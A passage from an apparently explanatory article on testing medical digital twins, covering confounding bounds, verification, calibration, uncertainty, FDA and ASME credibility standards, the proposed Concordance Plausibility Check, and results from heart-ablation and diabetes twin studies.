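In group 1, the twin's prediction is only 3 away from the treated patients' average, but almost everyone there received the treatment, so confounding cannot explain even that small difference. In group 2, the prediction is 10 away, but most patients did not receive the treatment, and they might have responded to it very differently. The records are therefore not enough to reject the prediction for group 2, but that does not make it better than the prediction for group 1.

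The researchers found the same with glucose. They plotted Pulse's glucose values against the patients' values for two groups, and the two plots looked almost identical, but the bounds refuted Pulse in only one group. An expert judging the twin from such plots could not have seen the difference.

### Limits of the method

The most important limitation Cornish and colleagues acknowledge is that patients or care may change between the test and the twin's use. Their records end in 2012. If hospitals now treat sepsis earlier, or see patients with different illnesses, the test may have rejected predictions that would be right today, or passed some that would be wrong. The bounds do not account for such changes, which are a separate problem from confounding.

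The researchers excluded patients who were missing any hourly vital signs in the first four hours, so their results apply to closely monitored patients. They also gave each virtual patient the median dose for its category, although real doses varied, so some of the mismatch could come from how they ran Pulse rather than from its equations. They describe how they grouped patients as ad hoc, and a different grouping might reveal other errors.

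A twin's developers could also misuse the method by presenting a lack of rejections as a success. If they tested only treatments that few patients received, the bounds would be so wide that almost any twin would pass. To interpret a pass, a hospital would need to know how wide the bounds were and how many patients each test included.

### When randomised data or known physics are enough

Records cannot certify a twin if researchers assume nothing about how patients came to receive their treatments. Cornish and colleagues accept that certification is possible in principle if there is no unmeasured confounding, and they name two situations that can guarantee that there is none.

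Randomisation is one way to narrow the range of 71 to 86. If a lottery had decided which 70% of the patients received the blood pressure drug, the other 30% would probably have averaged about 80 on it too. The range would shrink to about 80, with a margin for chance. A large trial would refute the twin that predicted 75 and support one that predicted 80.

This reply holds only for the treatments, patients and period that the trial covered. With 25 possible dose combinations each hour, there are 25⁴ = 390,625 possible sequences over four hours, and no trial could assign enough patients to each. If participants drop out for reasons related to their health, the comparison is no longer fully random. Even a perfect trial compares groups, so it cannot verify what the twin shows about a treatment's effect on one patient.

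Researchers have used trials to check twins in this limited way. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe SyncTwin, a method that estimates counterfactual outcomes from health records. When applied to UK records, it closely reproduced the effect on LDL cholesterol found in a large randomised trial, the Heart Protection Study. This is good evidence about one average effect on one measurement, but it would be weaker evidence about a different drug or about whether the method can tell which patients benefit most.

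A trial can also reveal confounding in ordinary records. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares the average outcome in a trial with the average in observational data. If the averages for comparable patients differ by more than chance would explain, confounding is a likely reason, and researchers should be wary of using the records to validate a twin.

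When a twin has proved accurate for one treatment, its developers may argue that it should be accurate for another. Laudy treats this as a separate assumption, which is more plausible if the treatments are similar, such as two doses of the same drug, and the twin uses the same internal model for both. It is much less plausible if one treatment is a drug and the other an operation, or if the researchers have data on only one.

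Small errors for each treatment can also add up to a large error in the comparison. Laudy measures a twin's error by the largest gap between the share of real outcomes and the share of simulated outcomes that fall below any given value. If this gap is at most 5 percentage points for each treatment, and blood pressure can vary over a range of 50 mmHg, the estimated average effect may be wrong by up to 2 × 0.05 × 50 = 5 mmHg. If the better treatment raises pressure by only 4 mmHg more than the other, the twin could recommend the wrong one. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* therefore treats a twin's counterfactual results as evidence that depends on stated assumptions and should be used only within a declared range of situations.

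The other situation is one where known physics completely determines what happens next from a patient's recorded condition and treatment. Nothing else the doctor knew could then affect the outcome, so there would be no unmeasured confounding. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be reasonable in some basic physics and engineering problems, such as fluid flowing through a pipe of known shape. It rarely holds for a whole patient, because records leave out much of what affects the body and chance also affects what happens.

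Equations can still help when no comparable patient has received a treatment, but only as far as they are right. Cao examined this in the weight-loss drug simulation described earlier. About a tenth of the simulated patients had lost at least 12% of their weight by six months and had no side effects, and none of them stopped the drug at that point. The records therefore contained no direct evidence of what would happen if such patients stopped. Cao proves that a mechanistic model can give a single answer if its equations are exactly right and the available data determine its parameters for these patients.

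In the simulation, the equations left out a habit of eating less that persisted after patients stopped the drug, and without correction they were inconsistent with the data in all 200 repetitions. When Cao let the twin depart from the equations enough to fit the data, the possible weight losses for these patients fell within a range 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points wide, depending on how large a departure was allowed. The range almost always included the true loss of 5.7%. A statistical model without any equations gave a single figure that was half a percentage point off.

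## How is a digital twin tested before it is used?

Before anyone relies on a digital twin, developers check the software and its calculations, fit the model to the patient, compare its predictions with measurements, and estimate how far off those predictions may be. These steps can reveal many errors, but developers cannot use records to confirm what the twin predicts about a treatment the patient never received.

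Scuoppo, Catalano and colleagues (2025) took models of six patients through this sequence in *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta*. Each patient had an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, close to the heart. Doctors judge the danger mostly by the bulge's diameter, but the artery wall tears when the stress in it exceeds its strength, so a model that calculated the stress might give a better warning. Each model starts from a CT scan and simulates how the wall stretches during a heartbeat. Nobody updates the models afterwards, so they are one-off simulations, but a full digital twin built on them would need the same tests.

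### Checking the software and its calculations

Code verification checks software for programming errors, often by giving it a simple problem with a known answer. Scuoppo and colleagues used a plain cylinder under pressure, for which a formula gives the stress in the wall, and report that the software's answer was within 0.6% of the formula's. However, their published formula and inputs give 40 kilopascals, not the 31.6 they list. With the same inputs, the usual formula for the stress around a cylinder would give 80. This may be only a reporting error, but an outside engineer could not repeat the check from these figures.

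A test like this can expose a wrong unit or sign. It misses mistakes in code that the simple problem never uses, such as the part that reads the scan, and it does not show that the equations suit the patient.

Solution verification measures the error that comes from calculating in small steps. The software divides the artery wall into a grid of small pieces, and engineers make the grid finer until the answer stops changing much. The error in the aneurysm's diameter was 5.7% with pieces 0.8 mm wide and 0.9% with pieces 0.6 mm wide. The researchers used the 0.6 mm grid because its error was below their limit of 1%. They also varied the software's numerical settings, and one value of a setting called mass scaling produced an error of 15.5%.

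Scuoppo and colleagues report these checks for only one of the six patients, and a grid that works for one patient may not work for another. In *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling* (2022), Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues simulated the electrical signal that crosses the heart in 24 patients, using four grids for each. On the second-finest grid, the error in the simulated ECG ranged from 1.7% to 10.9%. The error in the signal's travel time was below 0.14 milliseconds per centimetre in 23 patients but 0.46 in the other, and the researchers could not explain why. Testing the grid on one of the 23 would not have revealed this larger error. Software could in principle check the grid for every new patient, but Galappaththige and colleagues knew of no tool that did.

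### Fitting the model to the patient

Calibration means adjusting a model until it matches a patient's data. In the aneurysm models, the shape of the artery and the movement of its base came from the patient's own scans. Routine scans do not show the thickness or stiffness of the wall, so the researchers took plausible ranges from laboratory tests on other people's tissue, such as 1.2 to 2.9 mm for thickness.

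If no plausible values make a model fit, something is wrong with the model or the data. A good fit is weaker evidence, because different values can fit equally well. In a simplified artery, stretch depends on the wall's thickness multiplied by its stiffness. A wall 2.5 mm thick would therefore stretch as much as one 1.25 mm thick and twice as stiff, so a doctor could not tell which wall the patient has by matching the artery's diameter. The stress in the thinner wall, however, would be twice as high.

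People can also introduce errors at this stage. If an operator traces the artery on the scan by hand, a colleague may trace it slightly differently, and so may the same operator a week later. Galappaththige and colleagues suggest measuring both kinds of variation. Scuoppo and colleagues did not examine errors in turning the scan into a three-dimensional shape.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

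To validate their model, Scuoppo and colleagues compared the simulated artery diameter at the peak of the heartbeat with the diameter on a CT scan. They aimed for a difference of no more than 5% and achieved it in four of the six patients. They concluded that the model is credible enough to base decisions on, which is generous given these results. They validated the model on the same patients they had used to develop it. The model also started from each artery's shape at another point in the heartbeat, so the starting diameter may already have been close to the peak diameter.

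Comparing diameters also provides only indirect evidence about wall stress. The model would be useful for estimating that stress because, unlike diameter, it can't be measured in a living patient.

Stronger validation tests the model on new patients, then at other hospitals, then in later years, and each test can reveal a different fault. Suppose a hospital's scanner makes every artery look 2 mm wider than it is. A model tuned to that scanner could do well on new patients there and fail at a hospital with an accurate scanner. Testing in later years can reveal problems caused by changes in treatment or in the kind of patients the hospital treats.

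Developers also have to choose which output to test. For a model that suggests where to destroy heart tissue to stop an abnormal rhythm, they could check the simulated electrical signals or the suggested target itself. Galappaththige and colleagues consider a forward-looking clinical study of the final output the best test of a clinical tool. Developers can also hold back some of each new patient's data and check whether the fitted model predicts it. For example, they could fit Maria's glucose twin to her data from Monday to Friday, then compare its predictions with her weekend data before she relied on it.

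### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction may be off because of a lack of knowledge, which engineers call epistemic uncertainty, or because of natural variation, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the thickness of a patient's artery wall at a given spot has one true value that the doctor does not know, and a better scan could reduce that uncertainty. Blood pressure, however, varies from hour to hour, so even a perfect reading this morning would not give the exact pressure tonight.

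Engineers estimate how uncertainty in a simulation's inputs affects its output by running it thousands of times with randomly drawn input values, as they do in sensitivity analysis. The middle 90% of the results forms a 90% interval.

Scuoppo and colleagues wanted 10,000 results per patient, obtained by varying nine uncertain inputs. One simulation took about half an hour, so running 10,000 one after another would have taken seven months. Instead, they ran up to 63 per patient and used the results to train a surrogate, a faster model that approximates the simulation. The surrogate's average error was at most 0.2% for diameter but reached 9.2% for stress in one patient. Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues report in *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins* that more elaborate heart models can take several hours to simulate a single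 beat.

Across the six patients, the possible wall stress ran from 0.05 to 0.4 megapascals, an eightfold range. Wall thickness and blood pressure contributed most to this range, so a way to measure thickness would narrow it more than a better description of the tissue would. But the researchers treated all nine inputs as unknown constants, so their results do not separate lack of knowledge from natural variation.

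Separating the sources of uncertainty in a forecast affects what a doctor should do next. Suppose a glucose twin forecasts 120 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 6 from not knowing the patient's insulin sensitivity exactly and 8 from differences in how meals are absorbed. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is √(6² + 8²) = 10. For a bell-shaped distribution, the 90% interval is about 104 to 136 mg/dL. Measuring insulin sensitivity perfectly would narrow it only to about 107 to 133.

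How much an uncertainty matters depends on the question being asked. Galappaththige and colleagues repeated a study of where a pacing device should stimulate a scarred heart. The study had found that pacing close to a scar, rather than further away, produces more tissue with abrupt differences in electrical recovery, which may cause dangerous rhythms. The researchers enlarged and shrank the damaged zone around each scar to allow for errors in reading the scans. The finding held in all of a million random combinations across the 24 hearts. But the amount of such tissue in any one heart changed so much that they considered it unreliable for decisions about individual patients.

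### Do 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time?

To test a twin's intervals, researchers collect forecasts for new cases, wait for the measurements and count how many measurements fall inside their forecast intervals. With 100 independent forecasts and accurate 90% intervals, the count should be close to 90, usually between 84 and 96. A count of 70 would show that the twin is overconfident.

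Six patients are too few to test whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. If they did, all six measurements would fall inside in 53% of such tests. If the intervals contained the true value only 70% of the time, this would still happen in 12%. In the aneurysm study, one patient's measured diameter was outside the simulated range, and another's was larger than 94% of the simulated values, just inside a 90% interval. These results are a reason for caution but cannot establish how often the intervals contain the true value.

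A correct overall count can also hide overconfidence about one group of patients. If a twin's 90% intervals contain the true value for 95% of 80 younger patients and 70% of 20 older ones, the total is 76 + 14 = 90 out of 100, as it should be, even though the intervals are too narrow for the older patients. Very wide intervals can pass too. A glucose forecast of "40 to 400" will nearly always be right but seldom useful, so researchers need to report the width of the intervals as well as the count. They should also avoid treating 100 readings taken minutes apart from one patient as 100 independent tests.

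### How much testing does a particular use require?

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a computer model is credible enough for a particular medical-device use. In November 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed guidance based on that standard. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024) explains the approach.

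The company first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, including what other information will help answer it. It then rates the risk by the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is low if doctors use the model's output alongside other evidence, and high if the output alone determines treatment. The consequence can range from minor inconvenience to death. The higher the combined risk, the more rigorous the evidence for the model should be.

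For each kind of evidence, the company defines levels of rigour and picks one that suits the risk. A laboratory test, for example, might use one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. FDA recommends checking for programming errors, numerical error and agreement with the real world. Its guidance allows several kinds of comparison, including with laboratory, animal and clinical data, whereas V&V 40 mostly assumes controlled laboratory tests. ASME's worked example, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), concerns a fatigue test on part of an artificial knee.

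The invented example below applies the approach to two uses of an aneurysm twin. In the first, the twin can bring a patient's next scan forward but never delay it.

| | Bringing a scan forward | Deciding on surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Model's influence | Low: the doctor also considers the measured diameter and the patient's history | High: the calculated wall stress alone decides |
| Harm of a wrong decision | An unnecessary scan | A fatal tear or needless major surgery |
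| Numerical checks | A few patients | A wide range of patients, or every new patient |
| Validation | Diameter in a modest number of new patients | Many patients at several hospitals, followed to see whose artery tears |
| Uncertainty | Typical size of the error | An interval for each patient, with no recommendation if it spans both decisions |

The evidence from the six patients would be a start for the first use but far too little for the second. Even a large study would struggle to test the second use, because once a patient has had surgery, no one can know whether the artery would have torn without it.

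Neither V&V 40 nor the guidance specifies how much evidence is enough. NASA's standard for aerospace models prescribes a level of testing for each level of risk, but the V&V 40 committee left that judgement to each organisation, according to NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association. The FDA decides case by case and invites companies to discuss their plans with it before testing.

A company that cannot carry out its plan may narrow the context of use, which lowers the risk and the amount of evidence required, as IMAG's *ASME VV 40 Model Simulation Standard* explains. For example, the aneurysm twin could become one of several sources that a surgical team considers. This is sensible if the team actually weighs the other sources. But clinicians often follow wrong advice from AI systems, so a twin may influence their decisions much more than its stated role suggests. A company could test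 this by observing how doctors use the twin.

### Why the standard suits mechanistic models better

The FDA's guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles and excludes those learned purely from data. In a hybrid twin, it covers the equations but not a standalone learned component.

*Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* (Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues, 2025) explains how testing a mechanistic model differs from testing a learned one. The knowledge behind a mechanistic model should identify every input needed to predict the result. If it does, two patients with the same inputs should have similar results at any hospital, so a test at one hospital is evidence about how the model will perform at another. There is no such assurance that a learned model's inputs are complete. Suppose a network predicts fractures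 from bone density and age, and many patients at a second hospital take a drug that makes bone less brittle without changing its density. Patients with the same inputs would then have different fracture rates at the two hospitals.

Viceconti and colleagues argue that developers can adapt the usual steps to learned models. Their example is a learned surrogate for a mechanistic twin that calculates how much a patient's thigh bone would deform in a sideways fall. They propose checking that the surrogate gives exactly one answer for every permitted input and that changing an input by 1% does not change the answer abruptly. In validation, the surrogate's typical error was 194 microstrain, or millionths of the bone's length, and its largest was 1,282, just under the limit of 1,300. Further testing could put it over the limit, because the largest error found tends to grow as more cases are tested.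 These errors were measured against the mechanistic twin, not real bones, and the twin's own typical error was 7% of the largest strain measured in laboratory tests.

The difference between mechanistic and learned models is partly one of degree. Viceconti and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic models often leave out much of human biology, so their inputs may be incomplete too. They recommend approving learned models for a narrow use at first, on condition that the developers keep testing them in new settings.

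FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* gives separate recommendations for AI models that support applications for new drugs. It includes a section on keeping models credible throughout their use. It also calls for rating a model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*.

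### Testing a twin that keeps changing

A twin that passes these tests may not remain valid after an update. Sel and colleagues ask how often developers should repeat the validation but offer no fixed interval. A sensible interval depends on what has changed and how much harm a mistake could do.

If a twin only receives another blood pressure reading, an automatic check for impossible readings may be enough. If the software refits the patient's parameters, it can also test the new version against data it held back. If developers retrain a network, they need to repeat the validation. A new sensor also requires tests, even if the model hasn't changed, because the sensor's readings may differ slightly from the old one's.

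Developers can also check each forecast against the real measurement when it arrives. Suppose that only 38 of a twin's last 50 measurements fell inside its 90% intervals. Accurate intervals would contain 45 on average, and if the forecasts were also independent, a count of 38 or fewer would occur about three times in 1,000. Developers could then reasonably suspend the twin's advice and investigate. Daily checks will sometimes raise false alarms, so developers have to allow for repeated testing when they set the threshold.

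Sel and colleagues also suggest benchmark tests with unusual cases. Rerunning these cases after each update can show whether the twin has lost an ability, but not whether the hospital's patients have changed. If developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on these cases, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. A twin also needs a way to detect patients unlike those it was validated on and withhold advice for them.

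### The Concordance Plausibility Check

None of these tests shows what would have happened under another treatment. Farzi and colleagues proposed the Concordance Plausibility Check to judge whether the available evidence supports a twin's prediction of that outcome. Evaluators assess one claim at a time instead of approving the twin as a whole. Before seeing the results, they write down the patients, treatments, outcome and period that the claim covers, the assumptions behind it, and the thresholds for each check.

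The method uses three sources of evidence:

- **Observed data** can test the twin's predictions under the treatments patients received and, with defensible assumptions about confounding, limit the plausible size of a treatment's average effect. They never show both outcomes for one patient.
- **Simulation** can show both outcomes for a virtual patient, so evaluators can check whether the twin recovers the difference. Success shows only that the twin agrees with that simulator.
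- **Clinical knowledge** can rule out impossible results, such as a drug that works before the patient takes it. A plausible result may still be wrong.

Agreement between these sources may mean little if they share the same evidence. Suppose developers tune a simulator to one hospital's records, evaluators test the twin on those records, and the relevant clinical guideline relies mostly on studies of the same patients. All three could then repeat the same error. Evaluators therefore trace where each piece of evidence came from, then remove or vary the shared parts to see whether the conclusion changes. This check cannot help if every analysis depends on the same untestable assumption.

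The evaluators also look for contradictions. They might ask the twin about an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, for example, and treat any predicted effect as a warning. The final rule does not allow a good result on one check to make up for a bad result on another:

- **Fail** if any required check finds a confirmed contradiction.
- **Indeterminate** if no check fails but at least one remains unresolved.
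- **Pass** if every required check passes.

Farzi and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented figures for their example of a statin and dementia. Observed data suggest that the drug lowers the average five-year risk by 4 to 6 percentage points. The evaluators allow a margin of 1 point, which widens the range to 3 to 7 points. A twin's estimate of a 5-point reduction falls within this range, and the range excludes zero effect. The claim therefore passes if all the other checks pass too.

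If the evaluators had set a maximum range width of 3 points beforehand, the verdict would be Indeterminate, because this range is 4 points wide. It would also be Indeterminate if they could not defend the assumption that confounding was under control, however closely the numbers matched. A twin that predicted a 6-point increase in risk would fail if the evaluators confirmed that uncertainty in the estimates could not explain the gap.

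A Pass means the available evidence supports the claim under the stated assumptions at the time of the evaluation. It does not prove the prediction true or support a stronger claim. Even if the statin claim passed, the claim that the drug would prevent dementia in a particular patient would normally remain Indeterminate. New data, a revised guideline or a change to the simulator would require another evaluation.

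The rule is strict enough that many useful twins may not pass. Every claim needs at least five checks. If a sound twin had an 80% chance of passing each check independently, it would pass all five only about a third of the time. Farzi and colleagues accept that Indeterminate verdicts may be common, and they want developers to respond by collecting more evidence, making a narrower claim or withholding the twin from that use.

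The check is still a proposal, and Farzi and colleagues apply it only to the invented statin example. Nobody yet knows how often it would pass a wrong claim or fail a correct one. The researchers suggest measuring both error rates in simulations and then comparing the check's verdicts about average effects with the results of randomised trials.

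## What happened when digital twins were tried on patients and real records?

Doctors have used digital twins to plan heart procedures and to advise people with diabetes, and researchers have compared other twins' forecasts with health records. Many of the results are good, but patients who do well after following a twin's advice might have done just as well without it. To show that the advice helped, researchers need to compare these patients with similar patients who did not receive it.

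### Heart twins in the TWIN-VT study

In ventricular tachycardia, an electrical wave circles in the heart's lower chambers and makes them beat too fast to pump properly. After a heart attack, the wave often passes through a thin channel of living muscle that crosses the scar left behind. Doctors can treat this by ablation, threading a catheter into the heart to burn the channel. The channel is hard to find, partly because the arrhythmia often lowers blood pressure too far for doctors to map the wave during an episode.

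The TWIN-VT study tested whether digital twins could find the right places to ablate in advance. Jonathan Chrispin, Natalia Trayanova and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported it in the New England Journal of Medicine as *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026). The FDA limited the study to one hospital and ten participants, all heart attack survivors.

The researchers built a model of each patient's heart from an MRI scan, sent simulated electrical waves through it and looked for places where the waves began to circle. They destroyed those places in the model and tested it again, because burning tissue can create a new circuit. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* reports that doctors then loaded the twin's targets into the system that guides the catheter. They aimed only at those targets and did not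 look for their own, according to AP's *To fix a patient's irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital 'twin'*.

Each twin predicted that no arrhythmia could start once these places were destroyed. At the end of the procedure, doctors could not provoke an arrhythmia in any of the ten patients, and there were no complications. Two patients had a brief episode while healing. After more than a year, all ten were free of arrhythmia. Eight had stopped their anti-arrhythmia drugs, and the other two were on lower doses. Johns Hopkins University compares this with a usual long-term success rate of 60%.

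The "100% success" in the university's headline leaves out the two early episodes. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026) counts them as recurrences, which resolved after doctors adjusted the treatment. If success means no recurrence at any time, the treatment succeeded in eight of ten patients. That weakens the statistical case for the twins, because a treatment with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in eight or more of ten patients about 17% of the time by chance, but in all ten only 0.6% of the time.

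The 60% also comes from other patients rather than a control group, and success rates vary with the patients and the technique. De Riva, Evertz and colleagues (2025), in *Evoked delayed potential ablation for post-myocardial infarction ventricular tachycardia*, followed 130 patients at six centres who had ablation without digital twins after a heart attack. Their doctors burned places where the electrical signal lagged after an early heartbeat. The researchers counted every recurrence, even those before the patient left hospital, and after 12 months 71% of patients had had none (95% confidence interval 63% to 80%). If 71% is the fairer comparison, eight or more successes in ten would happen by chance about 41% of the time.

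Nobody in the study had a traditional procedure, so the results don't support Johns Hopkins University's further claim that the twin-guided procedures were faster and more accurate than traditional ones. They do indicate that doctors can carry out an ablation using only a twin's targets, and in these ten patients, doctors could not provoke an arrhythmia after ablating those targets. Researchers would need to randomise about 80 patients to each method to find out whether twins raise the success rate from, say, 60% to 80%. The team hopes to run a larger trial with other hospitals.

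### What the provocation test checks

Doctors try to provoke an arrhythmia by pacing the heart with regular beats, followed by as many as three or four early ones. An early beat may arrive while one end of a channel is still recovering from the previous beat. The electrical wave cannot enter there, so it travels round the scar, enters the channel from the other end and comes out at the first end, where the muscle has by then recovered and can conduct again. If pacing after the ablation starts no lasting arrhythmia, doctors call the patient non-inducible.

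The test checks the twin's prediction directly, but it is limited. Doctors pace from only a few places, usually while the patient is sedated or under anaesthetic and shortly after making the burns. Müller, Chakarov and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic value of non-invasive programmed ventricular stimulation after VT ablation*, list reasons why the result may not last, including changes in drugs, the effects of sedation, burns that are still developing, and chance.

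One study followed 138 patients who had ablation without digital twins, slightly more than half of whom had heart disease caused by blocked arteries. At the end of the procedure, doctors tested whether they could still provoke an arrhythmia, and 117 patients passed because they could not. Doctors repeated the test through the patients' implanted defibrillators, typically three days later, and provoked an arrhythmia in 21 of the 117. Over a median of about three years, roughly 39% of the patients who had passed the first test had another arrhythmia, compared with 46% of those who had failed it.

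Other studies find a somewhat larger difference. *Clinical outcomes after ventricular tachycardia ablation with or without induction* (Freedman, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 298 patients in which 29% of those who passed and 43% of those who failed had a recurrence or died within a year. *Acute post-procedural inducibility is a poor predictor of clinical outcomes* cites a registry of 2,061 patients in which those who passed had fewer recurrences and deaths. Passing is therefore a mildly good sign, but the year of follow-up in TWIN-VT is better evidence than the test on the day of the procedure.

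### Would other targets have done as well?

A patient who passes the test after a twin-guided ablation might also have passed if the doctors had chosen the targets themselves. An earlier study involving Trayanova's laboratory gives some idea of how likely that is.

Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions*, built heart twins of 18 patients in London before ordinary ablations. The doctors never saw the twins, and the modellers did not know what the doctors found. The doctors provoked 43 arrhythmias and, in 16 of them, recorded a signal that marks the critical channel. Thirteen of those signals were within 5 mm of a target identified using the twin.

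The researchers also divided each heart into 17 standard segments, 306 in all, and checked which ones the twin had flagged. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Doctors confirmed a critical site | Doctors did not |
|---|---|---|
| Twin flagged the segment | 13 | 47 |
| Twin did not flag it | 3 | 243 |

The twins missed few of the confirmed sites, but only 13 of the 60 flagged segments (22%) contained one. Some of the other 47 may have been false alarms. Others may have contained real circuits that the doctors did not find, because the researchers tested the twins from more places than doctors can pace in a patient and looked for circuits that would appear only after the first burns. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to know whether burning the extra flagged segments would have prevented recurrences.

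The doctors left 16 of the 18 patients non-inducible, although they had burned only 54% of the twins' target area. In two of the 18, doctors could not provoke an arrhythmia even before treatment. At a success rate of 16 in 18, ten successes in a row would happen about 31% of the time, so passing the test in TWIN-VT is not strong evidence that the twins' targets were better than the doctors' own. The London twins' targets were also only slightly smaller than the area the doctors burned, averaging 10.9 square centimetres compared with 11.5.

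| Study | Twin guided the ablation? | Patients | Non-inducible at the end | No recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIN-VT | Yes | 10 | 100% | 80% over about 13 months, counting the two early episodes |
| Waight and colleagues | No | 18 | 89% | Not part of the comparison |
| De Riva and colleagues | No | 130 | 78% | 71% at 12 months |
| Müller and colleagues | No | 138 | 85% | 60% over about three years |

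The groups differ in how ill the patients were and how hard the doctors tried to provoke an arrhythmia, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods.

A fairer comparison tests whether the simulation adds anything to the scan it is built from. Existing software can search an MRI scan for channels through the scar without simulating any electrical activity. Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Combined Anatomical and Functional Modelling with Purely Anatomical Assessment*, applied both methods to the same 18 patients. Both methods marked almost the same total area, but the twins found 13 of the 16 critical signals and the anatomical software found eight. With so few signals, a gap of five could be luck. The twins also found 51% of the abnormal electrical signals in the scarred areas, against 25% for the software, and that difference is unlikely to be luck. This is good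 evidence that simulating the electrical activity adds something.

How much the twins contribute is less clear. *Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of these patients, found abnormal signals at 45.5% of the points the twins had targeted and at 32.2% of other points. The three papers describe one group of people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The researchers also excluded another 17 patients, almost half of those screened, because their scans were not good enough to build a twin.

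### Diabetes twins

Diabetes researchers were using simulated patients long before "digital twin" became a common term in medicine. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. The simulator contained 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. A developer could run a new program on all of them and check for dangerously low blood sugar before asking permission to test it on real people.

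None of the 300 represented an identified patient, so they were a virtual cohort rather than digital twins. The FDA's decision supports the claim that such a simulator can screen out unsafe programs before human trials, but it does not show that the simulator can predict how a particular dose will affect a particular person.

Randomised trials have since tested twins of individuals. In one, the six-month trial mentioned earlier, 72 people with type 1 diabetes could replay past days on their own twins. All of them already used pumps that adjust insulin automatically. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of time participants spent in the target glucose range rose from 72% to 77%, about 72 more minutes a day. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over roughly three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. In a comparison period, the same people saw ordinary charts and statistics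 about their glucose, which had no effect beyond that of the pump.

This comparison is stronger than the one in TWIN-VT, and it supports the claim that the twin system improved glucose control. But the system both let people try out scenarios and used the twin to retune their pumps every two weeks, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The trial also did not test whether each replayed scenario was correct.

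For type 2 diabetes, twins mostly guide advice on food, exercise and sleep. *The effectiveness of digital twins in promoting precision health* (Shen, Chen and Ding, 2024) reviews a one-year randomised trial of such a programme with 319 patients in India. HbA1c improved significantly compared with standard care, but weight did not. The trial also reports a significant improvement in body mass index, which is hard to reconcile with the result for weight, because an adult's body mass index changes only when their weight does. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, which may have affected how carefully they ate.

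In 2025, Kevin Pantalone and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic published a trial of 150 people, about two thirds of whom joined a twin-guided programme. After a year, 71% of that group had an HbA1c below 6.5% without taking any glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with about 2% of those who received usual care. The twin-guided group lost 8.6% of their body weight, compared with 4.6% in the usual-care group.

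Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the programme also gave people sensors, an app and human coaches, and the usual-care group did not get the same support. Someone who sees their glucose jump after eating rice, and has a coach, may change their diet without any prediction from a twin. The trial shows that the programme as a whole worked. To learn what the twin added, researchers would need a third group with the same sensors and coaching but standard dietary advice.

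Counting favourable results across studies does not solve this problem. Shen and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of digital twins for various conditions and calculated that twins were effective for 36 of 45 outcomes, or 80%. Twenty of those outcomes came from the Indian diabetes trial, the only randomised trial of the 12. Five of the studies measured effects only on virtual patients, so their results are further predictions rather than observations.

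### Forecasts compared with patients' records

Researchers can also test twins against patients' records, as they did with the breast-tumour twins and the Pulse simulator. One study in Shen and colleagues' review modelled the blood circulation of 47 patients in France who had a large part of the liver removed. The simulated pressure in the vein that feeds the liver correlated well with the pressure doctors measured after surgery (correlation 0.75). High pressures identified three of the four patients whose livers later failed. These results support the model's forecasts for operations that took place, though four cases of liver failure are very few.

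In another study in the review, researchers estimated how survival among 134 patients with throat cancer would have changed if a digital twin had chosen their treatment. They estimated that survival would have been 3.7 percentage points higher than with the doctors' choices, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.75 points to a gain of 8.96. The patients received the treatments their doctors chose, so even a clearly positive figure would have been a prediction, untested in practice.

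The largest tests on records involve learned models. Delphi-2M handles a person's medical history much as a language model handles text. From the sequence of diagnoses and the age at each one, it predicts which diagnosis will come next and when. Fan and colleagues report that its developers trained it on 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research database, and that it predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. It can also generate possible health histories for up to 20 years.

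Artem Shmatko, Moritz Gerstung and colleagues, who developed the model, measured how well it ranked similar people by their risk of each disease. The average score across diseases was about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, and it fell to about 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead. They also tested the model on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. It ranked people somewhat less well there, but still far better than chance. Few learned twins have passed such a large test in another country.

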